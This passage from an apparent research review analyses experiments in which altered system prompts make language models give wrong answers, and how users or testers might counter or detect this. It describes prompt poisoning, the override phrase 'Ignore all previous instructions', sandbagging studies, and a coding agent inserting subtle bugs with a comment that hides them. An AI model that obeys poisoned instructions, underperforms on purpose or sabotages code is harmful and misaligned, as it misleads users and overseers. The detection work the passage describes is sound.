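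Li and colleagues then added countermeasures to the user's messages. With a zero-shot request to reason step by step, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 1.8% and 2.4% under the two example-based alterations (9 and 12 correct answers out of 500), the same range as without the request. The recovered fraction is within 1% of zero.

These scores are in line with the thinking-on results, so the request seems to have gone to a model that was already reasoning. The test is fair only for someone who uses the model in that mode. A more informative experiment would add the request with thinking off and compare the result with the scores of 39.4% and 41.0%. Those scores could even fall if the request makes the model reason at greater length.

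Two correct worked examples in the user's message helped only marginally. Wang and colleagues found that correct examples can lower a reasoning model's accuracy even when nothing else is wrong. This may have offset part of the examples' benefit, but the effect is far too small to explain why accuracy stayed so low. A reminder to the model, which Li and colleagues call the "Explicit Reminder", also failed. Anyone who repeats that test should record the reminder's exact wording and placement, because a reminder in the system prompt would rank above one from the user, but an attacker who controls the system prompt could delete it.

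Li and colleagues also report that the damage persisted over 500 turns of conversation. This is not very surprising, since the application sends the system prompt again with every request. But it does show that, at least over that length and in their setting, ordinary messages don't dilute the alteration until it no longer matters.

### Where the two versions disagree

In both versions, a bare request for steps did not restore correct answers. The results differ on whether reasoning models are harder to mislead. Guo and Cai found that flawed-reasoning examples had less effect on large reasoning models, which could work out the correct steps, detect the conflict with the faulty logic and hesitate before deciding. In the second version, Gemini-2.5-flash lost nearly all its accuracy under the same kind of alteration, and lost more with thinking on than off.

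The disagreement has no single obvious cause because the models, tasks, measures and examples all changed between versions. The change in examples may matter most. The flawed decimal examples in the first version end in correct answers, while the automated examples in the second end in wrong ones. A model that reasons carefully about the first kind has grounds to reject the fallacy and keep the answer. If it reasons carefully about the second kind, it could infer that it is supposed to give wrong answers.

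This explanation is speculative, but a tester could easily check it using one model whose reasoning can be turned on and off and two sets of flawed examples, one ending in correct answers and the other in false ones. If the first set did less damage with reasoning on and the second did more, both versions could be right about the alterations they tested. Until someone runs that comparison, the second version's accuracy scores deserve more weight than the first version's ratings, but they can't support a general claim that reasoning makes models easier to mislead.

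### Tests on newer models

As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a repeat of the step-by-step experiment. Pham and Le altered system prompts in a different way and asked for answers without explanations. In the closest study, published in June 2026, McAllister and colleagues put a contrary instruction in one agent's role description. They used all 164 HumanEval problems and two families of open models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3.

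In the relevant part of the experiment, three agents analysed the problem and planned a solution, and a fourth, the "Engineer", wrote the program. Under the altered role, the Engineer had instructions to insert subtle bugs that would look like honest mistakes. For Qwen 3.5, the table shows how many programs passed the tests, with B standing for billions of parameters.

| Model size | Ordinary role | Altered role |
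|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| 2B | 61.6% | 59.1% |
| 4B | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| 9B | 91.5% | 70.7% |
| 27B | 97.6% | 43.9% |

The alteration broke 88 of the largest model's programs and fixed none. The smallest model lost nothing, probably because it was too weak to carry out either instruction reliably. The pattern was less regular in Gemma 3, where the 12B model lost 27 points and the 27B model lost 24. The wording of the other instructions also mattered. With longer role descriptions taken from an existing software framework, the largest Qwen model fell only to 58.5%, and the 4B Gemma model improved from 30.5% to 40.2% when told to insert bugs. McAllister and colleagues suggest that the altered role may have kept this small model focused on writing code.

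The fall to 43.9% is smaller than Gemini-2.5-flash's near-total collapse on MATH, but the two numbers measure different things. In the altered role, the models were instructed to write programs that fail only on specific inputs, so some sabotaged programs may have passed because the tests did not cover those inputs. The role description also presented the bugs as a way to test reviewers, which may have made the models more likely to comply.

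The experiment had no step-by-step condition, but it did give the model correct reasoning. In a published example, all three planning agents specified the right limit for a loop. The Engineer then stopped the loop one step early and added a comment that made the limit look correct. The sound plan didn't keep that program correct, although detailed steps from the user had been enough for comparing decimals in the first version of the poisoning study. The type of alteration may explain the difference, since correct steps can replace a faulty method but don't cancel an order to produce faulty work. McAllister and colleagues had no run without the planning agents, so the plans may still have prevented some errors. Having later agents review and repair the program brought the largest model back to 97.0%.

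*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) compared newer models' accuracy when the reasoning steps were sound and when they contained errors. Mathematical errors lowered accuracy by 18% on average, but Gemma 3 4B lost 56%, GPT 5.2 lost 7% and the largest Qwen3 model lost only 3%. The errors were in the reasoning text, not in a system prompt, so the models had no standing instruction to accept them.

Larger models seem better at recovering from a false step, but they may also be more vulnerable to contrary instructions, since larger models in the Qwen 3.5 family were better at following an instruction to write faulty code. A test that used only flawed-reasoning examples might therefore make a large model look safe when a contrary instruction would still make it fail. The largest model in McAllister and colleagues' experiment had 27 billion parameters, and they leave open whether the pattern holds above 100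 billion.

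## Interpreting the score

Gemini-2.5-flash's near-zero MATH scores under the altered system prompts have two possible causes. The model may have followed the altered text and given wrong answers on purpose, or the text may have caused errors in its reasoning. More reasoning steps could help in the second case but not in the first.

### Obedience and derailed reasoning

The answer to the pen problem is 29. An obedient model would calculate 29 and then write 31. A model whose reasoning has gone wrong might copy a faulty multiplication from an example, write 4 × 12 = 42 and end with 23. Both answers count as wrong.

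As in the two-way review task, a multiple-choice score well below chance suggests that the model can identify the right answers. With ten options, guessing would give about 50 correct answers out of 500, so a score of 12 would be more than five standard deviations below chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that clinical psychologists use the same logic to detect people who feign impairment.

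This logic is weaker for MATH problems because they have open answers. A model that answered "7" to every problem would score close to zero without solving anything. But a flaw in reasoning usually causes errors on only some problems. Even a model that had fully adopted the false decimal rule would get many comparisons right. The MATH problems include algebra, geometry and probability, so a single fallacy is unlikely to produce wrong answers to nearly all of them. Gemini-2.5-flash's score of 0.8% under the contrary instruction therefore looks much more like the result of following that instruction competently than of confusion.

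Li and colleagues produced their contrary instructions by having a helper model summarise the original prompt's purpose, generate the opposite purpose and append it. The opposite of solving a problem could be solving it wrongly or declining to solve it, and declining takes no mathematical skill. A tester should therefore count refusals and missing answers separately from wrong ones.

The example-based alterations are harder to interpret because the automated versions add examples but not necessarily an instruction. With thinking on, Gemini-2.5-flash scored nearly as low with these alterations as it did under the contrary instruction. It probably inferred from the examples that its answers should be wrong, but accuracy scores alone can't confirm this.

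### Models that fail on instruction

Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes the study that introduced the term. The study's system prompt told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model gave wrong answers to questions it readily answered correctly under control instructions.

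Obedience of this kind can be almost complete. In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, Chaudhary (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on multiple-choice arithmetic fell from 97.8% to 4.0% when text in its context gave it a reason to score badly. The model calculated the right answer and then chose a different one. The effect was weaker on other tasks, such as science and technology questions, where the model's accuracy fell only from 81.8% to 68.2%. Chaudhary left Gemini-2.0-Flash out of the final comparison because its scores of 0% on two tasks seemed to come from invalid replies.

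Current models can also give the wrong answers that a specified misconception would produce. Yeltekin (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, asked 13 models to answer 60 questions about short Python programs as if they held a particular misconception. One program uses `and` to check that a list isn't empty and that its first item equals 1. Python stops after the first check if the list is empty, but a beginner may think it always evaluates both and so predict an error. Claude Opus 5 chose the answer that the misconception predicts in 96.7% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 95.0%. Both had answered all 60 questions correctly when asked to solve them normally.

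Smaller models were less reliable. Qwen3-coder, a 30-billion-parameter model trained for programming, gave the misconception's answer only 45.0% of the time and the correct answer 53.3% of the time. Its reasoning began with the misconception and then turned to solving the problem. Yeltekin's questions came with an open request to simulate a student, so the results show what the models can do when asked, but not how often they would accept a concealed order in a system prompt.

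The wording of the instruction also matters. Cacioli gave three small models ten-option questions and a system prompt that told them to "deliberately underperform". None scored significantly below the 10% expected from guessing in any of four subjects. When the prompt instead told them to pick the least likely answer, two of the models scored 5.4% or less in six of their eight results, so those two could avoid the right answer even though the vaguer instruction hadn't made them do it.

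The third model, Llama-3-8B, did score lower when told to underperform. Under the original option order, its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, and it chose option E about half the time. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli moved the options to new positions, and the model still chose E about half the time. It was right in 72.1% of cases when the correct answer was at E, and in 4.3% when it was at A. The model had followed the instruction by favouring one position, largely regardless of the question. A fall in accuracy can therefore result from following the instruction without showing that the model could have answered the missed questions correctly.

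### Context that misleads without an order

Other experiments lowered accuracy with text that contained no instruction to fail. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam and added an irrelevant passage to the questions. The passage damaged the reasoning itself, but the replies kept their usual form and coherence. A wrong solution that is fluent and orderly is therefore poor evidence that the model was following an instruction to fail.

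Earlier mistakes in a conversation can have a similar effect. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), models attempted each problem 50 times with and without such mistakes in the context. GPT-4.1's accuracy on a problem after two mistaken answers was almost unrelated to its accuracy without them (correlation 0.13). The correlation for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.52. Models can therefore fail on problems they usually solve, so a high score under the original prompt doesn't prove that a later failure was deliberate.

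False examples can also lower accuracy without teaching the model to reverse its answers. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on eight classification tasks. Its average accuracy fell from 69.5% without examples to 52.8% with eight examples with deliberately swapped labels, but it didn't learn the swap as a new rule. By contrast, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested could learn swapped labels on some tasks. A model that has learned such a rule gives wrong answers without being told to and without making a reasoning error, so those two causes are not always distinct.

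Stronger models may resist following flawed steps even when told to. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, gave models a student's faulty solution with the final answer removed and told them to continue the student's logic without correcting it. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the student's wrong answer in 21.6% of cases and the correct answer in 70.4%. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, at its low reasoning setting, reached the student's answer in 50.6% of cases and the correct one in 20.3%.

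This makes it less likely that faulty steps alone could bring a capable model's score close to zero. However, Ikram and colleagues showed their models one student's faulty solution to the same problem, while the altered system prompts contained several examples that ended in wrong answers. Unlike a single mistake, a set of examples can suggest that the model should give wrong answers in general.

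### What the step-by-step request recovered

When a request also raises accuracy under the original prompt, the recovered fraction defined for the recovery test sets too low a target. A stricter version uses the accuracy that the same request gives under the original prompt:

R = (A⁺(sₚ) − A(sₚ)) / (A⁺(sₜ) − A(sₚ)).

In the earlier example, the stricter fraction is 40/60, or 67%, where the simpler one gave 100%.

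The table shows this applied to Li and colleagues' zero-shot request, "Let's think step by step". The calculation is based on the assumption that Gemini-2.5-flash would still score about 93% when the request is used with the original prompt.

| Alteration | Without request | With request | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-answer examples | 12 of 500 (2.4%) | 9 of 500 (1.8%) | −0.7% |
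| Flawed-reasoning examples | 9 of 500 (1.8%) | 12 of 500 (2.4%) | +0.7% |

The assumption hardly matters, because both fractions would still be within 0.8% of zero if the score under the original prompt were between 80% and 100%.

Li and colleagues conclude that the request "inadvertently reinforces" the attacker's logic, because the model has no sound examples to guide its steps and relies on the false ones instead. The scores don't support this. Each change is 0.6 points, or three problems. The standard error is 0.6 to 0.7 points for each score and about 0.9 for the difference between two scores, so a change this small could easily be due to chance. Even if the request had made three correct answers wrong and corrected none, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25.

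The changes also go in the wrong direction for their explanation. Flawed-reasoning examples supply the false steps that the request is supposed to reinforce, yet accuracy rose slightly under that alteration. Over both alterations together, the model solved 21 problems without the request and 21 with it. The two scores with the request are the same as the two without it, but in reverse order. This is probably a coincidence, but if someone swapped the labels by mistake, the request had no effect on either score.

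The experiment could hardly have detected reinforcement, because a model that solves only 9 or 12 problems has almost no accuracy left to lose. It could have detected a benefit much more easily. Allowing for the usual margin of error, the request recovered at most about 3% of the lost accuracy under either alteration. The request was useless in that setting, but there is no evidence that it did harm.

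### Rechecking the results for GPT-3.5

Li and colleagues treat GPT-3.5 as an exception, reporting that the alterations caused no significant drop in its accuracy on MATH. They suggest that older models may be less vulnerable. But the bracketed figures in their tables are relative falls for the newer models and percentage points for GPT-3.5. A newer model's drop from 76.4% to 37.4% therefore appears as 51.0%, while GPT-3.5's drop from 25.8% to 12.2% appears as 13.6%, although it is a relative fall of 53%.

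The relative fall is the better measure of how often an alteration works. Suppose a model solves a share A of the problems under the original prompt, and the alteration makes it fail on a fraction q of those. Its new accuracy is

A(1 − q),

if it never gets a problem right by luck. The relative fall is then q, whatever the value of A. The fall in points is Aq, which can never exceed 25.8 for a model that starts at 25.8%.

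The table gives relative falls for separate calls with the altered text in the system field.

| Alteration | GPT-3.5, MATH | GPT-4o-mini, MATH | GPT-3.5, HumanEval | GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary instruction | 53% | 51% | 75% | 82% |
| Wrong-answer examples | 26% | 47% | 53% | 72% |
| Flawed-reasoning examples | 19% | 49% | 55% | 74% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini lost about the same share of their correct answers under a contrary instruction. The false examples affected GPT-3.5 less than GPT-4o-mini, especially on MATH. A plausible reason is that a direct order requires little interpretation, while a model shown false examples has to infer that its own answers should be false.

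GPT-3.5 was also an exception in long conversations on MATH. When the altered text was in the system field, its accuracy rose under all three alterations, from 21.2% to between 22.6% and 26.0%, while GPT-4o-mini lost at least half of its accuracy. The rises for GPT-3.5 may be noise, since the largest, 4.8 points, is less than two standard errors. Its accuracy with unaltered prompts varied almost as much, from 21.2% to 25.8%, depending on where the prompt was and whether the problems came in one conversation. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 still lost between 40% and 68% of its accuracy in long conversations.

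### Controls for a sound test

To show why accuracy fell, the recovery test needs three controls in addition to repeated runs and a question-by-question comparison:

1. Work out which wrong answer the alteration predicts for each question, and count how often the model gives it.
2. Search the reasoning trace for the right answer.
3. Run the questions under an irrelevant system prompt of the same length.

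The tester can write the flaw as a small program that predicts wrong answers. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) does this for 101 mistakes that students make in mathematics. One is to treat √(a² + b²) as a + b. For someone who walks 8 blocks east and 3 north, this gives a straight-line distance of 11 blocks instead of about 8.5. The tester can then sort replies, as Yeltekin did, into correct answers, errors that the program predicts and other errors. A contrary instruction should produce mostly errors that the program doesn't predict.

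A low match doesn't rule the flaw out, because models apply false rules imperfectly. When Chen and colleagues described the mistake to three large models and told them to make it, the models gave the predicted answer in only 47.5% of cases on average. A high match shows that the flaw shaped the answers, but the model may still be able to answer correctly. Yeltekin's best models matched the misconceptions almost perfectly and could also solve every question.

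The reasoning trace can help show whether a model is obeying an altered prompt. Ikram and colleagues give an example in which a model has to explain why a student answered 4 to a problem whose correct answer is 10. The model sets up the right equation, finds x = 10, and then subtracts 6 for no good reason to reach 4. They call this pattern "correct-then-fudge". If it is common under an altered prompt, the model is probably obeying that prompt.

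Models sometimes give a final answer that contradicts their reasoning without being told to. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that Gemini Pro 1.5, when asked whether one place lies further south than another, reasoned correctly but gave the wrong final yes or no in 7 of 10 attempts. The tester should therefore compare how often this happens under the altered prompt and the original.

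A control with an irrelevant system prompt measures how much accuracy falls merely because the model has more text to process. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless words between the system message and the question. Average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 for GPT-5.4 on four sets of questions. The largest change for any model was a gain of 8.5 points. Added length is therefore very unlikely to explain a loss of 50 or 90 points, though it could explain a loss of 3. A separate control moves the altered text into the user's message to test whether the system prompt's higher rank matters.

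Performance on individual questions changed more than the small averages suggest. GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points overall on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, but 26.2 points on the tenth of the questions where its score fell most. Gains on other questions offset much of this loss.

Zhang and colleagues could measure this because they collected 20 answers per question with the irrelevant text and 20 without it. One answer each would not have been enough, since some answers change between runs even when the prompt stays the same. To estimate how much of the change came from this variation, they sampled repeatedly from the answers given without the added text and compared the samples as if they came from different conditions. They then subtracted the apparent change from their results. A tester can do the same with answers collected under the original system prompt.

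Repeated answers alone aren't enough to determine why a model failed. A model that follows the altered prompt should fail on nearly every attempt, but the economics exam study found that some kinds of model also repeat an answer more consistently after an irrelevant passage has corrupted their reasoning.

When an altered prompt produces a middling score, it also helps to check which questions the model still gets right. Derailed reasoning should usually affect hard questions most, so a model that fails easy ones and passes hard ones may be following an instruction to underperform. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used this idea on tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. They told models to act with extra caution, either on one category of request or only when a trigger phrase appeared. Their statistic flagged at least 80% of these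 cases, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models. The statistic is less suited to an instruction that covers every question, because the model then fails easy and hard questions alike and resembles a weaker model. To detect such an instruction, the tester needs an earlier score from the same model under a system prompt known to be sound.

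## Why the altered text governs the reasoning

A step-by-step request directs the model back to the problem, but the model still writes every step with the altered system prompt in its input. The reasoning therefore isn't an independent check on that prompt.

### The system prompt acts on both the steps and the answer

Let s be the system prompt, u the user's message, r the reasoning steps and a the final answer. The probability that the model writes certain steps and then a certain answer is

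p(r, a | s, u) = p(r | s, u) × p(a | r, s, u).

Here p(r | s, u) is the probability of the steps, and p(a | r, s, u) is the probability of the answer once the model has written them. By the chain rule, their product is the joint probability of the steps and the answer for any language model. The system prompt s appears in both terms, so an altered prompt can lead the model to false steps, or to a false answer after sound steps.

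A user who asks for steps changes u but not s. Suppose the model reasons soundly on a share g of the problems and then gives the answer its steps support in a share h of those cases. If unsound steps never lead to the right answer, accuracy is g × h, and how much the request can help depends on whether the alteration lowers g or h. A contrary instruction might leave g at 0.9 but lower h to 0.02, for an accuracy of 1.8%. Even if the request then made the reasoning perfect, accuracy would rise only to 2%. Flawed examples might instead lower g to 0.02 and leave h at 0.9. Accuracy would again be 1.8%, but a request that raised g to 0.5 would increase it to 45%.

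Gemini-2.5-flash recovered almost nothing when the user asked for steps, so either h was very small or the request didn't raise g. A tester with an open model could find out which by taking steps that the model wrote under the original prompt, removing the final answer, and letting the model finish under the altered prompt. A correct answer would mean that the false steps were the problem, while a wrong answer would mean that the altered prompt was acting on the answer directly.

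McAllister and colleagues' coding experiment came close to this, because the Engineer with the altered role broke many programs that ordinary agents had planned. That suggests that a contrary instruction affects the output, but it doesn't show whether flawed examples, which contain no order to fail, do the same.

### A request that contradicts nothing

Simply asking a model to reason step by step adds no facts and doesn't conflict with an instruction to answer wrongly, so the model can follow both. Examples of flawed reasoning also give the model a pattern for those steps.

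Early work on ranking instructions distinguished such compatible requests from conflicting ones. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to put system messages above user messages, and user messages above text from tools. They called a lower-ranked instruction "aligned" if it fits the goals and rules of the higher-ranked ones, and "misaligned" if it doesn't. If the system message tells the model to act as a car salesman and the user asks for replies in Spanish, the request is aligned and the model should follow it. If the user tells the model to sell a car for $1, the request is misaligned and the model should ignore it or refuse.

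To teach the model to follow aligned instructions, Wallace and colleagues split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts placed at different ranks. They then trained the model to respond as if the request were whole. A request for reasoning steps, like the request for Spanish, concerns the form of the reply. A model with this training would therefore combine that request with the altered system prompt and produce the wrong answer with steps.

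In a narrow application, the request may not count as an instruction. Wallace and colleagues argued that an assistant whose only task is to process text, such as summarising it, should treat everything the user enters as text to process. In one of their training examples, the system message is an instruction to list the main verbs in a passage, and the passage contains an order to become a greeting bot. The correct reply is still a list of verbs. An assistant that sorts reviews could likewise treat "think step by step" as part of the review.

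A user's reminder of the true task, such as "Give the correct answer, whatever the examples above show", does conflict with an altered prompt that calls for wrong answers. For such conflicts, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. Under an altered system prompt, the same training would lead the model to ignore the user's reminder.

The conflict in the poisoning study was less clear-cut. Li and colleagues appended the contrary text to the original prompt, so a single system message contained instructions both to do the task and to do the opposite. A user's reminder would contradict the appended text and agree with the rest. Rank can't settle a contradiction within a single message. The model may have given more weight to the appended text because it came last, or because it looked like a correction. In the first version of the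 study, the appended text opened with the word "UPDATE".

### Testing the explanation by rank

Li and colleagues attribute the failure of the user's countermeasures to a "strong hierarchical bias", meaning that models give the system prompt priority over the user. If this bias is the cause, the same altered text should do less damage in the user's message, where it has no more authority than the question.

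They ran each alteration in both places, so their own results provide a check. The table shows accuracy under the contrary instruction, both when each problem had its own call and when all the problems shared one long conversation.

| Model and task | Separate calls: system field | Separate calls: user's message | Conversation: system field | Conversation: user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash, MATH | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 5.2% |
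| GPT-5-mini, MATH | 3.0% | 2.4% | 3.8% | 6.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, HumanEval | 8.5% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, HumanEval | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.5% | 12.8% |

In separate calls, moving the altered text from the system field to the user's message made almost no difference to accuracy. Gemini-2.5-flash solved 4 of the 500 MATH problems with the contrary text in the system field and 2 with it in the user's message. Across these two models, both tasks and all three alterations, accuracy was higher with the text in the user's message in seven of the twelve comparisons and lower in five.

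In the conversations, though, accuracy was higher in all twelve comparisons when the altered text was in the user's message, by 0.4 to 8.0 points. The comparisons share problems and models, so they are not independent, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance. The system field seems to give the text slightly more influence in a long conversation.

Rank is only one possible reason for that advantage. In conversations, the original, sound prompt also worked less well when placed in the user's message. Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.8% on MATH that way, compared with 90.4% when the prompt was in the system field. Instructions in an early user message may lose influence as later messages pile up. An application that summarises older messages, as the one in the first version of the study did, might also shorten those instructions or drop them.

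This comparison is a weak test of rank because the scores in separate calls are so close to zero that the system field could hardly have lowered them. More importantly, rank is supposed to decide between competing instructions, and a plain maths question doesn't compete with the altered text. A better test would add the same reminder to the user's message in both conditions. If rank matters, the reminder should recover more accuracy when the altered text is also in the user's message. The alteration should leave accuracy at 30 or 40%, so that scores can rise or fall.

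Placement can matter even when no instructions conflict. *Position is Power* (2025) compared models' outputs when information about a demographic group was in the system prompt with their outputs when it was in the user's message. The models described the group with more bias when the information was in the system prompt, and the gap grew with model size. The system field therefore has some influence of its own, but the near-identical collapses in separate calls suggest that an altered prompt's effect doesn't depend on that influence.

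### How often the system prompt wins

Models often fail to follow the system prompt when the user openly contradicts it, so they don't reliably put it first. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models 100 writing tasks, each with two incompatible requirements, such as at least ten sentences and fewer than five. One requirement was in the system message and the other in the user message, and a program checked which one each reply met. The researchers also ran every pair with the positions swapped.

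When given a single requirement, the models met it in 74.8 to 90.8% of cases. When the system's requirement conflicted with another, the models met only the system's requirement in an average of 9.6% (the Qwen model) to 45.8% (GPT-4o-mini) of replies. Adding an instruction to the system message to always follow its requirement helped some models. GPT-4o reached 63.8% on the simpler prompts, the best result in the study.

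The models didn't follow the user's message in all the other cases, since a reply that mixed the two requirements, for instance by giving the text in both French and English, counted as meeting neither. The models also strongly favored certain requirements, whichever message contained them. They seldom mentioned the contradiction, from 0.1% of the time for Qwen to 20.3% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and even when they mentioned it, they didn't always follow the system message.

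The models in that study are now old, and developers have since trained newer ones on such conflicts. Spelling out the order of precedence in the prompt doesn't seem to be enough, though. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that this helped little on IHEval, an earlier benchmark.

More recently, *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 41 conflicts over things like language, format, tense and tone. When given only one of the two conflicting instructions, each model followed it more than 94% of the time. When given both, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system's instruction in just 10% of replies, the lowest share of any model, while the most compliant model followed it in 96%.

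A high share doesn't prove that the model treats the system message as an authority, because the model might just prefer whichever instruction comes first. To test this, Balp-Straffon and colleagues ran a control that put both instructions in the user's message. Their System Authority Delta is the share of replies that follow the system message in a conflict, minus the share that follow the first instruction in the control. A model that follows the system message in 60% of conflicts and the first instruction in 40% of controls has a delta of +0.20. The table gives the published values.

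| Model | System Authority Delta |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 |

Moving an instruction into the system message made the two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B less likely to follow it. Gemma-3-27B showed no effect, as expected, because its software merges the system message into the user's turn. Within the Gemma 4 family, the effect was greater in larger models.

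The user's wording also mattered. When the user's message began with "Ignore all previous instructions", the two Llama models followed the system prompt in at most 2% of cases, while the three models with clearly positive deltas had no such drop. That phrase is a standard opening for an attack, but when the system prompt has been altered, it might be the user's best chance of overriding it on a model like Llama-3.1-8B. The models that resist the phrase would also be the hardest for the user to correct.

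So whether a reminder works probably depends on the model, and a tester could measure the delta before trying one. But the conflicts in both studies were about form. A model that readily switches from French to English when the user asks may not switch as easily from wrong answers to right ones.

### Reading the outcome inside the model

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also tested whether they could predict which instruction the reply would follow from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. To do this, they trained a simple classifier called a linear probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, they used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

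The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5. But some requirements nearly always win, so a classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the two messages and which instruction was in the system message already reached 0.80. The activations therefore added 17 points. Shuffling the labels reduced accuracy to about 0.5, as expected. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b reached 0.95 and 0.93.

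If the same holds for altered prompts, the direction of the model's reasoning may be largely set before it writes its first step. Asking for more steps would then change little. This is a guess, because Llama-3.1-8B has no built-in reasoning, and long reasoning could still reverse an early tendency.

A probe can also pick up a signal that has no influence on the reply, so the researchers changed the activations directly. They trained a separate probe for each of four conflicts, averaged the four directions, and added the result to the activations at the model's twelfth layer. The share of coherent replies that followed the system prompt rose from 0.132 to 0.530. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised the share only to 0.156.

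The rise to 0.530 may be somewhat overstated. In one published example, from a run with weaker steering, the system prompt specified the present tense and the user specified the past. The steered model used the future tense, and the checking program counted this as present because it found no past-tense verbs. Steering also failed entirely in two of the eight set-ups and was tried on only one model. Still, it shows that a model can contain a usable signal for following the system prompt even when it nearly always follows the user. A provider with access to the activations might be able to steer the model towards the user instead, but someone typing in a chat window can't.

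### Instruction-following and imitation

If rank explains little of the collapse, a simpler account is that models follow clear instructions wherever they appear. Developers train models to follow the instructions in their input, and a contrary instruction is easy to carry out. The first version of the study by Li and colleagues gives roughly this explanation for why such instructions worked in every setting. They are unambiguous, and nothing prevents a model from following them as long as they break no safety rule.

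This account fits the results on placement, since a clear instruction is still clear when it appears in the user's message. It also fits the failure of the bare request, because a model can follow both the request and the altered text. It fits the reminder result less well, because the reminder is itself a clear instruction and comes later in the conversation than the altered text. Some other factor must have decided the outcome, perhaps rank, or perhaps the amount of text, since the reminder was one line and the altered text included several worked examples.

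Imitation could explain the effect of the example-based alterations, because language models continue patterns, including patterns of wrong answers. If so, the effect should depend on how closely the user's question resembles the examples. Consistent with this, the first version of the study found that wrong-answer examples mainly affected related questions, while contrary instructions affected far more questions.

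Simple imitation can't easily explain Gemini-2.5-flash's collapse across the varied MATH problems in the second version. The model probably inferred from the examples that its answers should be wrong, and it may have followed that general rule like an instruction.

The two accounts are hard to separate when the examples come with an order to follow them. A tester could compare three versions of the altered prompt: one with only the examples, one with only a sentence stating the rule behind them, and one with both. If the sentence alone harms the model's answers as much as the examples do, the rule is probably enough to cause the effect. The tester should also include questions that don't resemble the examples, because the effect should weaken on those questions if the model is imitating the examples, but not if it is following a general rule.

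The distinction affects how a user could respond. Correct examples might counter imitation by supplying a rival pattern, although two of them barely helped in the second version of the study. If the model has inferred a rule, the user would more likely need to state the opposite rule outright, and whether that worked would depend on how the model settles conflicts.

### Where a conflict can go wrong

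Even a model that recognises the order of precedence may fail to apply it. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, divide the process into three stages. The model has to identify the relevant instructions, resolve any conflict between them, and then carry out its decision in the reply. They used reasoning traces to find the stage at which a reply first went wrong:

- **Identification:** the trace leaves out or misstates an instruction that the model should have followed.
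- **Conflict resolution:** the trace includes the right instructions but gives precedence to the wrong one, or overlooks the conflict.
- **Realisation:** the trace reaches the right decision, but the reply violates it.

One study tested Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on conflicts between a system instruction and a later user message, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges in between. Another model read each reasoning trace and classified the failures, so the counts depend on that model's judgement and on how well the traces reflect the tested models' actual reasoning.

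The models failed at different stages. With no exchanges inserted, Qwen3.6-35B mostly failed to resolve conflicts over the form of its reply. With more exchanges inserted, it increasingly failed to identify the system's instruction. When users tried to extract protected information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed at the last stage. In one published example, the system message forbade revealing an access code, and the user asked for the system's instructions as pseudocode. In its trace, the model noted that the reply must not contain the code, but it included the code anyway.

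A user facing an altered system prompt would benefit if the model overlooked the altered text, gave precedence to the user, or wrote the right answer despite having decided to obey the alteration. Merely asking the model to reason step by step doesn't make any of these more likely, because it leaves the altered text in place and gives the model no competing instruction to prefer. Longer reasoning might even help the model identify the altered text and follow it more exactly.

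Kariyappa and Suh also show how quickly a model can stop following a system instruction when a user opposes it. They told Gemma-4-31B to respond only in English, and the user later asked it to rewrite its previous reply in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time with one exchange in between, but never with eight. It could still detect the conflict almost perfectly when they asked about it directly.

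By contrast, the altered prompts in the poisoning study kept their effect over 500 turns. The models and tasks differ, but so does the behaviour of the users, who in these long conversations only asked questions and never opposed the altered text. A system instruction may last indefinitely unless someone contradicts it, and then fade within a few exchanges. If so, an explicit reminder might work better late in a conversation than at the start. A tester could check this by comparing the effect of the same reminder after one turn and after fifty.

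### One false step and a standing instruction

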